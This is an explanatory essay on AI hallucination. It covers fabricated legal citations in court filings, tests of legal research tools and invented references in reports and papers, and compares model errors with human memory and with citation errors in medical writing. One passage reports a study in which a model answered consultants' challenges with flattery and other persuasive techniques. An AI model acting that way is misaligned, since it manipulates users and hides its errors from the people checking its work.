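Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting similar decisions in April 2025. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases from 12 countries that spring. In June 2026, the AFP story *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* put the total at 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

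Charlotin's quarterly case count has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible because AI use among lawyers has been rising rather than falling. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

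The count for the latest quarter is probably too low, because some decisions reach the database late. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal software, counted 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October. The database therefore grew by 150 cases in the next six weeks, more than the 117 it listed for the whole quarter. Some of the decline may also be because judges no longer think an invented citation is worth writing about, or because the errors are now harder to notice than a nonexistent case.

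### Why the count gives no error rate

When a model invents a citation in a filing, the citation enters Charlotin's database only if the person drafting the filing misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. His count also depends on how many filings people draft with AI, which nobody knows.

Very different error rates can produce the same number of court decisions about invented cases. Suppose people file a million AI-drafted briefs, 1% of them cite an invented case, and courts issue decisions about a tenth of those. That gives 1,000 decisions. There would also be 1,000 decisions if people filed 100,000 briefs, 20% of them cited an invented case, and courts issued decisions about a twentieth of those.

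Comparing the count with all court business doesn't help either. American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year, but a large share are traffic matters and other routine business in which nobody cites a precedent. Including those cases makes a thousand or so bad filings look negligible.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It isn't meant to cover every fake citation. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so The Decoder's description of them as filings by lawyers was misleading. Each entry is one decision, which can cover half a dozen invented cases.

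Differences between countries are equally hard to interpret. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially good because US court records are easier to get. In AFP's figures, Canada had only 173 cases, but that was about four per million people, compared with about three in the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so its total isn't comparable with Charlotin's.

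Estimating a rate requires checking a defined set of documents, including the ones nobody complained about. England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) did something like this after one of its lawyers put AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. Managers reviewed 78 of the lawyer's cases and found no similar problems, according to Legal Futures. Even if those 78 were a random sample, the true rate could still be almost 4%. The result also covers only one lawyer, who may not have used AI in most of the cases.

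### Three cases from 2026

In a lawsuit, each side can check the other's citations. That check failed in a dispute over legal fees between a lawyer, Tom Withers, and the City of Aberdeen. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi listed six invented cases in three filings, four cited by the city's lawyers and two by Withers's. Three of the six cases were in a filing that challenged the size of the other side's legal bill. All four lawyers learned from the judge that their own filings cited invented cases, so neither side had pointed out the other's.

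On each side of a Mississippi case, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI without verifying its output, and a local lawyer had signed the brief without reading it, so nobody had checked the brief despite its two signatures. In June 2026, the judge cancelled the trial, removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from appearing in the district's courts for two years, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case*.

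In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a Delaware dispute about advance payment of legal costs, the opposing lawyers told the court on 27 January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI and filed a corrected version. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the corrected version had removed quotation marks but kept the false statements of law.

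For example, the corrected brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people who manage others' interests almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the organizations they serve. *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such principle. The lawyer had told the court that the authorities "are real" and supported the argument. They were real, so a check for nonexistent cases would not have caught the misuse of *Perconti*.

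This lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool he used, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November the court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm, which had rules on AI use and had trained more than 200 employees, according to InternetUA's *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати* (2026).

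*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes the third case, which also involves the CPS. A boy challenged its decision to continue prosecuting him, and the prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which everyone now agrees doesn't exist. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers answered that the principles she had stated weren't in that case either.

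The High Court ([2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin)) called the episode "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the challenge could succeed only if the principles themselves were wrong in law, and they weren't. An invented source therefore doesn't prove that the claim attached to it is false. The court didn't say how *R v J* got into the record, and people miscite cases without AI too, so this isn't a confirmed hallucination.

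Replacing a false reference with a real one is also not enough. The writer has to read the new source as carefully as any other, and will be tempted to skip this when the sentence is already written and only needs a citation.

### How commercial legal research tools performed

Lawyers can buy research tools that search a collection of real cases and statutes before answering. In early 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said this kind of retrieval reduced hallucinations in one of its products "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*.

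They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and put the questions to two Thomson Reuters products, a rival from LexisNexis, and GPT-4. Then they read the answers by hand. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, didn't address the question, or made correct claims without citing anything. The last column leaves out incomplete responses:

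| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Error rate among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

The legal AI products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but their rates were still far from zero. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was about twice as likely to be wrong as one from Lexis+ AI.

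The tools made several kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Given a question based on the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalizing same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law answered as if the premise were true and added more false details.

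Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval is difficult in law. The answer to a legal question may be spread over decades of decisions, or no court may have settled it. Search tools mostly look for similar wording, so they may return a passage from the wrong state or decade. A narrow exception can also conflict with a general rule that appears far more often in the model's training text.

These rates probably overstate the errors in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues designed the questions partly to expose weaknesses. The tests also took place in 2024, and the vendors have since changed their products. People still quote the rates as current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives such systems' hallucination rates as 17% to 33%.

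Later tests have covered other systems. In October 2025, Vals AI reported that three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT each got roughly four out of five research questions right, but it didn't test the products that Magesh and colleagues had examined. In the study by Fan and colleagues, about 36% of GPT-5.2's legal claims still failed with web search on. The best systems on the Harvey LAB-AA benchmark rarely invent anything material, but the benchmark gives the agent the client's files and doesn't require it to find the law. None of these results shows how often today's Westlaw or Lexis tools get the law wrong.

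### Invented references in papers and official reports

Error rates are easier to measure in scholarly publishing, because an auditor can check every reference in a set of papers. In a 2025 study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental disorders, then looked up all 176 references and found that 35 (20%) were invented. Of the 141 real ones, 64 had errors such as a wrong DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a paper. The remaining 77, or 44% of the total, were real and correct.

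GPT-4o invented a larger share of its references on less familiar subjects: 6% on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Many of the invented references included a DOI that opened a real paper on an unrelated topic, so a working link doesn't prove that a reference is real. GPT-4o is an old model, and here it worked from memory. Fan and colleagues found that web search prevents most such inventions in newer models.

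In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, reported on all 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It confirmed about 100 invented references in 51 papers, roughly 1% of the total. If a typical paper has 40 references, that is about one reference in 2,000. This rate is much lower than Linardon's mostly because authors chose most of the NeurIPS references themselves and presumably removed some of the invented ones, while Linardon's team counted everything the model produced. The remaining invented references still got past authors and peer reviewers who are among the world's best-informed people on language models.

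The best-known consultancy case is a report that Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. It reviewed a computer system that helps penalize welfare recipients. In 2025 Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to refund its final payment. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

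Rudge objected to how Deloitte corrected the report. Deloitte had replaced some invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims weren't based on any particular evidence. The report may still have reached sensible conclusions, as the English prosecutor did, but a department that pays for a review of evidence needs to know that someone looked at the evidence before writing the conclusions.

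Invented statistics are harder to check than invented references. A reference has a title that someone can search for, but a sentence such as "43% of small firms have no data policy" may come with no source. The checker has to ask where the number came from and delete it if nobody can say.

### Four checks, in order

A checker can test each claim in four steps. It makes sense to check first that the source exists, because this is usually the quickest step and the next two are impossible if it doesn't.

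| Question | How to check | Example of what it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Find it in an independent database and match the title, author, date and number | "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
| Does it say what the draft claims? | Read the passage and enough around it to know whose view it is | The principle credited to *Perconti* | A changed word or digit that leaves the general point intact |
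| Is the quotation or figure exact? | Compare it word for word, with its unit, date and denominator | A paraphrase inside quotation marks | An exact quotation from law that a court has overruled |
| Does it still hold? | Look for later decisions, retractions, corrections or newer data | The *Casey* standard after 2022 | Relevant sources that the draft leaves out |

A checker has to confirm that a cited case exists without relying on the model that wrote the draft, as the lawyer in *Mata* learned. The checker also has to open the case itself, not just find a mention of it. A search for "Varghese" will now find real decisions and articles that discuss the invented case, and UNC Law Library describes how legal databases have had to decide how to represent such authorities. Even official documents can contain invented cases. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out a Mississippi judge's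 injunction and reassigned the case after the judge's orders had cited fabricated parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent decision (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

Checking whether a source supports the claim takes longest and is the check people are most tempted to skip. A passage quoted from a judgment may come from a dissent or summarize an argument the court rejected. In a research paper, the passage may describe someone else's results. Most of the failed claims in Fan and colleagues' web-search tests were not supported by the source they cited.

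The same steps work for statistics. Suppose a draft contains this sentence: "Stanford researchers found that up to a third of the citations produced by legal AI tools are fake."

The sentence passes the first check because the study by Magesh and colleagues exists. It fails the second because they measured the share of responses with a hallucination, not the share of citations, and their definition includes false statements about real cases. It is also inexact, since the figure of a third applies to one product and the others were at about 17%. Finally, it needs a date, because the tests were run in 2024. An accurate version would no longer support an argument about fake cases: "In tests run in 2024, three legal research tools gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of questions."

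Careful writers get figures wrong too. AFP dates the start of Charlotin's database to April 2023, but Charlotin's own account in the *ABA Journal* puts it two years later. Anyone who copied AFP's date would be citing a real source that contains it, and would still be wrong. Checkers should trace facts in secondary sources back to someone who was in a position to know.

Hicks points out that AI also makes legal arguments that hurt the client in ways that are easy to miss. A brief can cite only real, current and accurately quoted cases and still omit the decision that defeats it. Finding that decision takes someone who knows the field or is willing to research the question from scratch.

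### What checking costs

Whether AI saves time depends on how long these checks take. If drafting with AI saves H minutes and the draft contains n claims that each take t minutes to check, the net saving is H − nt minutes.

Suppose a lawyer would need ten hours to research and write a brief, and can produce a draft with AI in four. The draft has 40 claims that cite a source. At five minutes per claim, about the pace of Fan and colleagues' checkers, the lawyer spends 3 hours and 20 minutes on checking and still saves 2 hours and 40 minutes. The break-even point is nine minutes per claim. If the cases are long and each claim takes 15 minutes, checking takes ten hours, and the AI draft has cost the lawyer four hours more than doing the work by hand. (The ten hours for the traditional method already include reading the cases.)

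| Checking method | Time for 40 claims | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Existence only, 1 minute each | 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| All four checks, 5 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| All four checks, 15 minutes each | 10 hours | −4 hours |

Checking only whether cited sources exist seems to save time, largely because it skips reading them. Suppose six of the 40 claims in a brief are wrong, two because the source doesn't exist and four because a real source doesn't support the claim. An existence check would leave those last four errors in the brief.

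Spot checks have a similar weakness. If the lawyer fully checks ten claims at random, there is about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the six errors. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to discard the draft, but the sample contains only 1.5 of the six errors on average. If the draft has just one error, the sample misses it three times out of four, and one invented case is enough to get a lawyer fined.

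Some documents suit AI drafting much better than others because they take less time to check. A long memo that relies on three well-known sources is quick to check, since the checker can read each source once and test many claims against it. A literature review with 150 references takes much longer. Drafting with AI also saves more time if the model gives the exact page and passage for each claim, although the checker still has to read the surrounding text.

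Financial penalties alone give lawyers a rather weak incentive to check. At $400 an hour, the 3 hours and 20 minutes in the example cost about $1,330. A $2,500 fine outweighs that only if a lawyer who skips the check has a more than 53% chance of being fined. Removal from a case, a two-year ban or a lost client is a stronger deterrent. Dishonesty afterwards can make the penalty worse. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an unverified AI draft and for not being forthcoming about it.

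Such filings also harm people who did not write them. New York judge Linda Kevins, quoted by AFP, warned that they waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, and can harm the reputations of judges falsely named as having written invented opinions. In the Mississippi dispute, both clients lost their lawyers and their trial date, although the judge in that case had accused neither client of wrongdoing.

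### Whether people check

Surveys suggest that many people don't check AI output consistently. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report on trust in AI. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures don't show how often this happened or how much was at stake, because someone who once sent an unchecked AI-written email counts the same as someone who files unchecked briefs every week.

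Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people about 936 tasks they had used AI for at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The study relied on self-reports and can't establish causation. But if confidence in AI does reduce critical thinking, a larger share of the remaining errors could get through as models improve, because a person who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 citations has less reason to open the next one.

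We can't tell from court cases how common checking is, because lawyers who catch an invented case before filing leave no record. But the cases do show that warnings and expertise aren't enough. The Delaware lawyer knew the risks and chaired an AI subcommittee. In the Mississippi case, the lawyer who drafted Withers's brief told the judge in January 2026 that she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but the judge didn't believe her. Two months after that hearing, she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited more nonexistent cases and statutes, and she admitted that she hadn't checked those either.

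## Comparing model errors with human memory and human error

Defenders of language models often respond to complaints about hallucination by pointing out that lawyers miscited cases and witnesses misremembered events long before the models existed. When Dario Amodei made this point in May 2025, he said only that he suspected models hallucinate less often than people, though in more surprising ways. Dataconomy's *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (2025) quotes him as saying that "it really depends how you measure it", and Madhyamam's *AI hallucinates less than humans* reports that he also mentioned how common errors are in politics and the media.

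The remark doesn't seem to rest on any published test. Business Today reported that he mentioned internal quizzes at VivaTech 2025, but that Paris trade fair took place in June, after the article appeared, so the quizzes are very weak evidence.

### The argument that people do it too

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, goes further than Amodei. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes a talk in which Hinton called hallucinations "exactly what people do". Hinton added that a network stores no text, only adjusted numbers. It therefore has to rebuild each answer. Much psychological research suggests that human memory also rebuilds the past, often without the person noticing which parts are new. By this argument, fabrication is no more reason to exclude models from serious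 work than to exclude people.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares models to students. A student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could guess "Thomas Edison", and such guesses would occasionally earn a point. The same student could write a whole essay about Edison's cotton gin, citing an invented book by an invented historian. Hardly anyone does, because the tiny chance of a better grade isn't worth the embarrassment. Alexander thinks models make things up as students would if they felt no embarrassment, because models feel none.

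This resembles the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which tests reward bluffing, but Alexander's version gets one step wrong. He writes that pretraining rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones, but pretraining scores the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. After "my friend Mr.", the model scores best by giving "Smith" a probability of perhaps 1% and spreading the rest over other surnames, which accurately expresses its ignorance. The guess becomes a bluff only when the software picks one name and prints it without its probability.

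Alexander also says that the model knows what it's doing, because researchers see activity related to deception while it hallucinates. The doubt signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in a Gemma model supports only the weaker claim that a model often has a hint that it might be wrong.

Gary Marcus denies that people hallucinate as language models do. ChatGPT once claimed that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspects that it scrambled a real fact, since an illustrator named Gary Oswalt worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus writes that he has never met a person who made up something so outlandish, except as a joke, and that forgetting where he put his car keys has a different cause. He may be right about the cause, but someone deciding whether to use a model mostly needs to know how often it errs and whether anyone will notice, and the psychological evidence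 is more useful for that.

### What memory experiments found

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale, and retell it several times. In the story, a man fights alongside ghosts and dies at sunrise when something black comes out of his mouth. Bartlett reported in 1932 that people dropped details and made the strange parts more ordinary. He called this reconstructive memory, in which people fill in missing elements as they remember, and distinguished it from accurate rote recall.

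Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, point out that Bartlett published samples of the retellings but no overall figures, and that later researchers had failed to replicate his results. In one attempt, people's recall improved over repeated tests when the delays were short. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, then followed his procedure more closely and tested people after 15 minutes, one week and six months. People forgot and distorted the story, according to lecture slides by Van Selst (2013). Bartlett's main finding seems to hold, at least over long delays.

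The wording of a question can also change what people remember. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. The average estimate was 40.5 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed into" each other, and 31.8 when it said they "contacted" each other. In a second experiment, they showed 150 students a film of a crash and asked a week later whether they had seen broken glass, though the film contained none. Of the 50 who had been asked about speed with the word "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had been asked with "hit". Misleading questions can also lead models into error. One legal research tool, for example, accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented.

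Psychologists partly explain such mistakes as failures of source monitoring, the process of working out where a memory came from. People have to infer whether they saw, heard or imagined something from clues such as how vivid the memory is, so they can mistake a detail from a question for one from the film. A model answering from its parameters has a similar difficulty, because it may have learned a fact from thousands of documents and usually has no reliable record of which ones.

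Roediger and McDermott's experiment is the closest match to a confident model error. They read six lists of 12 words to 36 students. One list was "table, sit, legs, seat, soft, desk, arm, sofa, wood, cushion, rest, stool", all words that people associate with "chair", which they never read out. After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, having been told not to guess. They wrote down the missing word 40% of the time, about as often as words from the middle of the list. Other wrong words turned up on only 14% of lists, so the students weren't guessing wildly.

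A few minutes after the last list, the students rated how sure they were that they had heard various words:

| Type of word | Students who said they had heard it | Students who were "sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Words they had heard | 86% | 75% |
| The missing word, such as "chair" | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related words | 21% | Close to 0% |
| Unrelated words | 2% | Close to 0% |

This looks a lot like a model replacing Elon Ganor with Elon Musk. In both cases, strong associations produce a specific answer that nothing in the input supports.

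These results make memory look worse than it usually is. Roediger and McDermott mostly chose lists that had produced the most errors in a 1959 experiment. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott later tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found that some misled people far more often than others. The 40% is therefore not an everyday error rate, and neither is a model's score on a benchmark of deliberately hard questions.

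Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested something closer to everyday memory by using real events whose details they could verify. The events were a mask-fitting session for hospital staff and an audio-guided art tour (TheScienceBreaker, *How accurate is our memory*). People described them in their own words between two days and two years later. Between 93% and 95% of the details they gave were correct, far more than memory scientists had predicted in a survey. But they recalled at most about 25% of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

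In the terms used for AI systems, these people had low coverage and an error rate of 5% to 7% among the answers they gave. They kept errors low partly by leaving out whatever they had forgotten, which free recall allows but a list of specific questions doesn't. Participants in *Minimal memory for details in real life events* (Misra, Marconi and colleagues, 2018) didn't have that option. They wore cameras while walking set routes for an hour, then judged whether video clips came from their own walk, and did barely better than chance.

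Diamond also cautions in *How accurate is our memory?* that nobody in his study faced leading questions, false information or similar events they could mix up. Accuracy may also fall with time. People's memories of verifiable events on 11 September 2001 were 88% correct after a week and 77% over the first year, according to Scientific American's *Our Memory Is Even Better Than Experts Thought*.

Marcus's claim that people rarely invent things wholesale has some support. In *The Difference between Right and Wrong*, a study of how younger and older adults retold short stories, people usually left things out, and details they had made up entirely were so rare (0.01%) that the researchers didn't analyze them.

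The clearest human parallel to a model's wholesale invention is confabulation in people with severe memory impairment. Their false memories range from small inaccuracies to bizarre stories, and they often stay confident even when shown contrary evidence. The word may describe models well, but the comparison is a poor defense of using them, because a hospital wouldn't trust a patient with this condition to keep its medication records.

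### How often medical authors misrepresent their sources

Memory experiments test people without notes. Professionals writing journal articles can look everything up, so their errors are a better comparison for a model with search. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers compared claims in medical papers with the cited sources. By "quotation" they mean any claim with a reference, not only words in quotation marks.

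Across about 32,000 quotations, 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). 8.0% had major errors, which usually means that the source didn't support the claim. One early study found authors stating that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and citing sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Another 7.8% had minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, where authors cite a review for a finding from another paper.

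The same researchers had reported a much higher rate ten years earlier, when *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) found errors in 25.4% of quotations and major errors in 11.9%. The drop doesn't show that authors have become more careful, because many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, and authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. If checkers find 25 errors among 100 references, the rate looks like 25%, but those references were probably cited for about 156 claims, so the rate per claim is 16%. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this, the older studies gave 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* made a similar correction in 2017 and arrived at 14.5%.

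The quotation error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. More prestigious journals did only slightly better. Results differ widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They think their overall figure is more likely too low than too high, partly because many checkers stopped at the first error in each quotation.

Baethge and Jergas attribute many errors to time pressure, misreading, or revisions that separate a reference from its claim. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so very few authors can have used ChatGPT, which was released at the end of that period. Human error alone will be harder to measure in later studies.

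Models with search did worse in Fan and colleagues' tests, where 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims about academic research and 53% of GPT-5.2's failed. But the models faced deliberately hard questions with limited access to PDF files, while medical authors choose their own topics and usually know the literature. The comparison suggests that these two older models were less careful with sources than medical authors, but we can't tell from it by how much, or whether the same is true of newer models.

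### People and models on the same task

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with summaries of the same material by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The material came from five collections, which included very long documents, groups of related documents, and European legal texts in 24 languages.

Three people rated each summary without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and for how informative they were. Summaries by GPT and Claude scored slightly higher than human ones for coherence. This may explain why some earlier studies, which asked only which summary people preferred, found models as good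 as human writers or better.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues then used four automatic tools to split each summary into single claims and check them against outside sources. Human summaries got higher factuality scores on all four, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. If each score is read as the share of claims that were correct, people made 4 to 13 fewer errors per 100 claims. This is only a rough guide because the tools calculate their scores in different ways.

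The comparison depended on the definition of an error. In summaries of scientific work for a general audience, people scored below the models' average on faithfulness, where the tools counted anything absent from the source as an error. People did better than the models on factuality, where the tools also accepted facts from elsewhere. Human writers had often added true background to help the reader, while the models' additions were more often fabrications.

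The study has some weaknesses as a comparison with people in general. Its main human summaries were reference texts that came with the collections, and a tired person summarizing reports at work might do worse. But when the researchers collected new summaries, the human advantage in faithfulness grew. The study is also partly out of date because all three of the leading American models now have successors.

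No comparable public test seems to exist for closed-book questions. Suppose a pharmacist took AA-Omniscience, answered the 3% of questions that fell within her expertise, got 95% of those right and declined the rest. Her net score would be 2.7, far below Claude Fable 5.2's 67, but 5% of her answers would be wrong, compared with 13% of Fable 5.2's. Amodei could cite the net scores and Marcus the error rates. Fable 5.2 would answer far more questions correctly, but the pharmacist would be more reliable on the questions she was willing to answer.

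### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in people too. In a 1960 experiment by Joe and Pauline Adams, people who were completely certain how to spell a word were right only about 80% of the time. In the word-list experiment, students were "sure" they had heard 75% of the words that were read to them and 58% of the missing words. If we pair a true memory with a false one at random, they would be more certain of the true one 59% of the time, counting ties as half. As a rough comparison, the same measure based on hedges was 57% for the models that Sadi and colleagues tested.

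The students did much better when associations weren't misleading them, since they were almost never sure about an unrelated word. So human confidence is fairly reliable in general but fails in particular situations that mislead people. Models' stated confidence also carries some information. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models usually reported lower confidence in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, but their confidence in the hallucinated answers was often still high. For DeepSeek at its low reasoning setting, the two averages were nearly identical.

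Challenging a model doesn't always help either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasive techniques such as flattery. People also defend their mistakes, as the lawyers in *Mata* did when they kept defending invented cases.

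The analogy is weaker for invented sources. When medical authors misquote a paper, the paper nearly always exists. People do occasionally cite nonexistent works. In 2017, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described how hundreds of papers had cited "The art of writing a scientific article", a made-up example from a publisher's formatting instructions. But those authors had copied a false reference or left it in a template, and a person who makes up a new one is usually committing fraud. Models have routinely made up references without intent to deceive, though not on every topic. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with broad consensus. In Linardon's study, GPT-4o invented 20%.

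Memory experiments can't show how much it helps people to have the source available. Roediger and McDermott's students would have stopped believing that "chair" was on the list if they had been able to reread it. Medical authors can reread their sources, yet they still get one claim in six wrong, perhaps because many don't look again. Baethge and Jergas's first advice to authors is to read the paper they're citing. A model's output can contradict a document in its context, as Vectara's summaries and the legal benchmark showed. A person can often fix an error just by looking at the source, but a model may have to generate the answer again or have something else check it.

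Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, think the main difference is where errors occur. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when they're tired. Casinos rotate their dealers and surgical teams count their instruments because these patterns are well known. Schneier and Sanders write that a language model, by contrast, might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

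Schneier and Sanders overstate how random model errors are. Models make more errors about obscure people than about famous ones, and all five models that Sadi and colleagues tested did worse on specialist questions than on general ones. Schneier and Sanders do note some human-like tendencies, such as favoring familiar names, and they're right about the practical problem. A senior lawyer reviewing a trainee's brief expects weak arguments and perhaps a wrong page number, and wouldn't normally suspect that the trainee had invented a judge's opinion. A reviewer who knows how models fail can learn to check for invented opinions, though the pattern of errors may change with the next model.

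Another difference is that thousands of people may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance of misremembering a certain dose, independently of each other. About ten will get it wrong, and their colleagues can correct them. If 1,000 clinics instead rely on one model that gets 1% of doses wrong and always gives the same answer, there is a 1% chance that every clinic gets this dose wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that two given doctors are both wrong, while a second copy of the model would repeat the first one's mistake.

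Real cases are less extreme. Human errors aren't independent, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and authors copy mistakes from each other's papers. In the word-list experiment, students often made exactly the same error. Models also vary, and the three chatbots each gave a different meaning for "PGGB". Asking a model from another company is therefore a better check than asking the same one twice, although models trained on much of the same text may still share errors.

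Using one model everywhere also has an advantage, because a developer who fixes an error fixes it for everyone. Medical authors have misquoted their sources at about the same rate for forty years, despite repeated warnings. By contrast, Anthropic's newer models make far fewer errors on AA-Omniscience than its older ones.

People also have to answer for their errors. A court can fine a lawyer or bar one from practice, and a doctor can lose a license. Alexander's student stays quiet for fear of looking foolish. Nothing comparable happens to a model, so responsibility falls on whoever uses or sells it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. Such liability gives companies a reason to check their systems, but it doesn't make the chatbot's next answer more reliable. Developers can train a model with penalties for wrong answers,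 which might discourage guessing as embarrassment does for students. Merely telling models about the penalty wasn't enough in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

### What the comparison can justify

Human error is a good argument against rejecting a model for a single fabrication. In medical journals, about one cited claim in twelve seriously misrepresents its source, yet doctors keep reading them because they are useful and important claims can be checked. It would be unreasonable to hold a model to a stricter standard just because it's a machine.

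But the fact that people also make mistakes can't refute the claim that models are unfit for high-stakes work, because that claim doesn't require models to be perfect. Testing it means comparing the model with whatever it would replace. In professional work, that is usually a person who can consult reference books and colleagues and who may lose their job over a serious mistake.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist working from memory would get the maximum dose wrong for 10% of drugs. Looking up each drug cuts this to 1%, and a colleague's check catches half of the remaining errors, which leaves 0.5%. A model with a 3% error rate is more accurate than the pharmacist's memory, but relying on it alone would produce six times as many errors as the lookup and check together.

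Suppose the hospital gives the model a drug database, which cuts its error rate to 0.8%, and has a pharmacist check its answers. That error rate is below the first pharmacist's 1%. But if the checker catches only a quarter of the errors because they're in unfamiliar places, 0.6% will get through, which is slightly worse than before. If models err in "more surprising ways", as Amodei suspects, more mistakes can reach the patient even when the model makes fewer than a person would.

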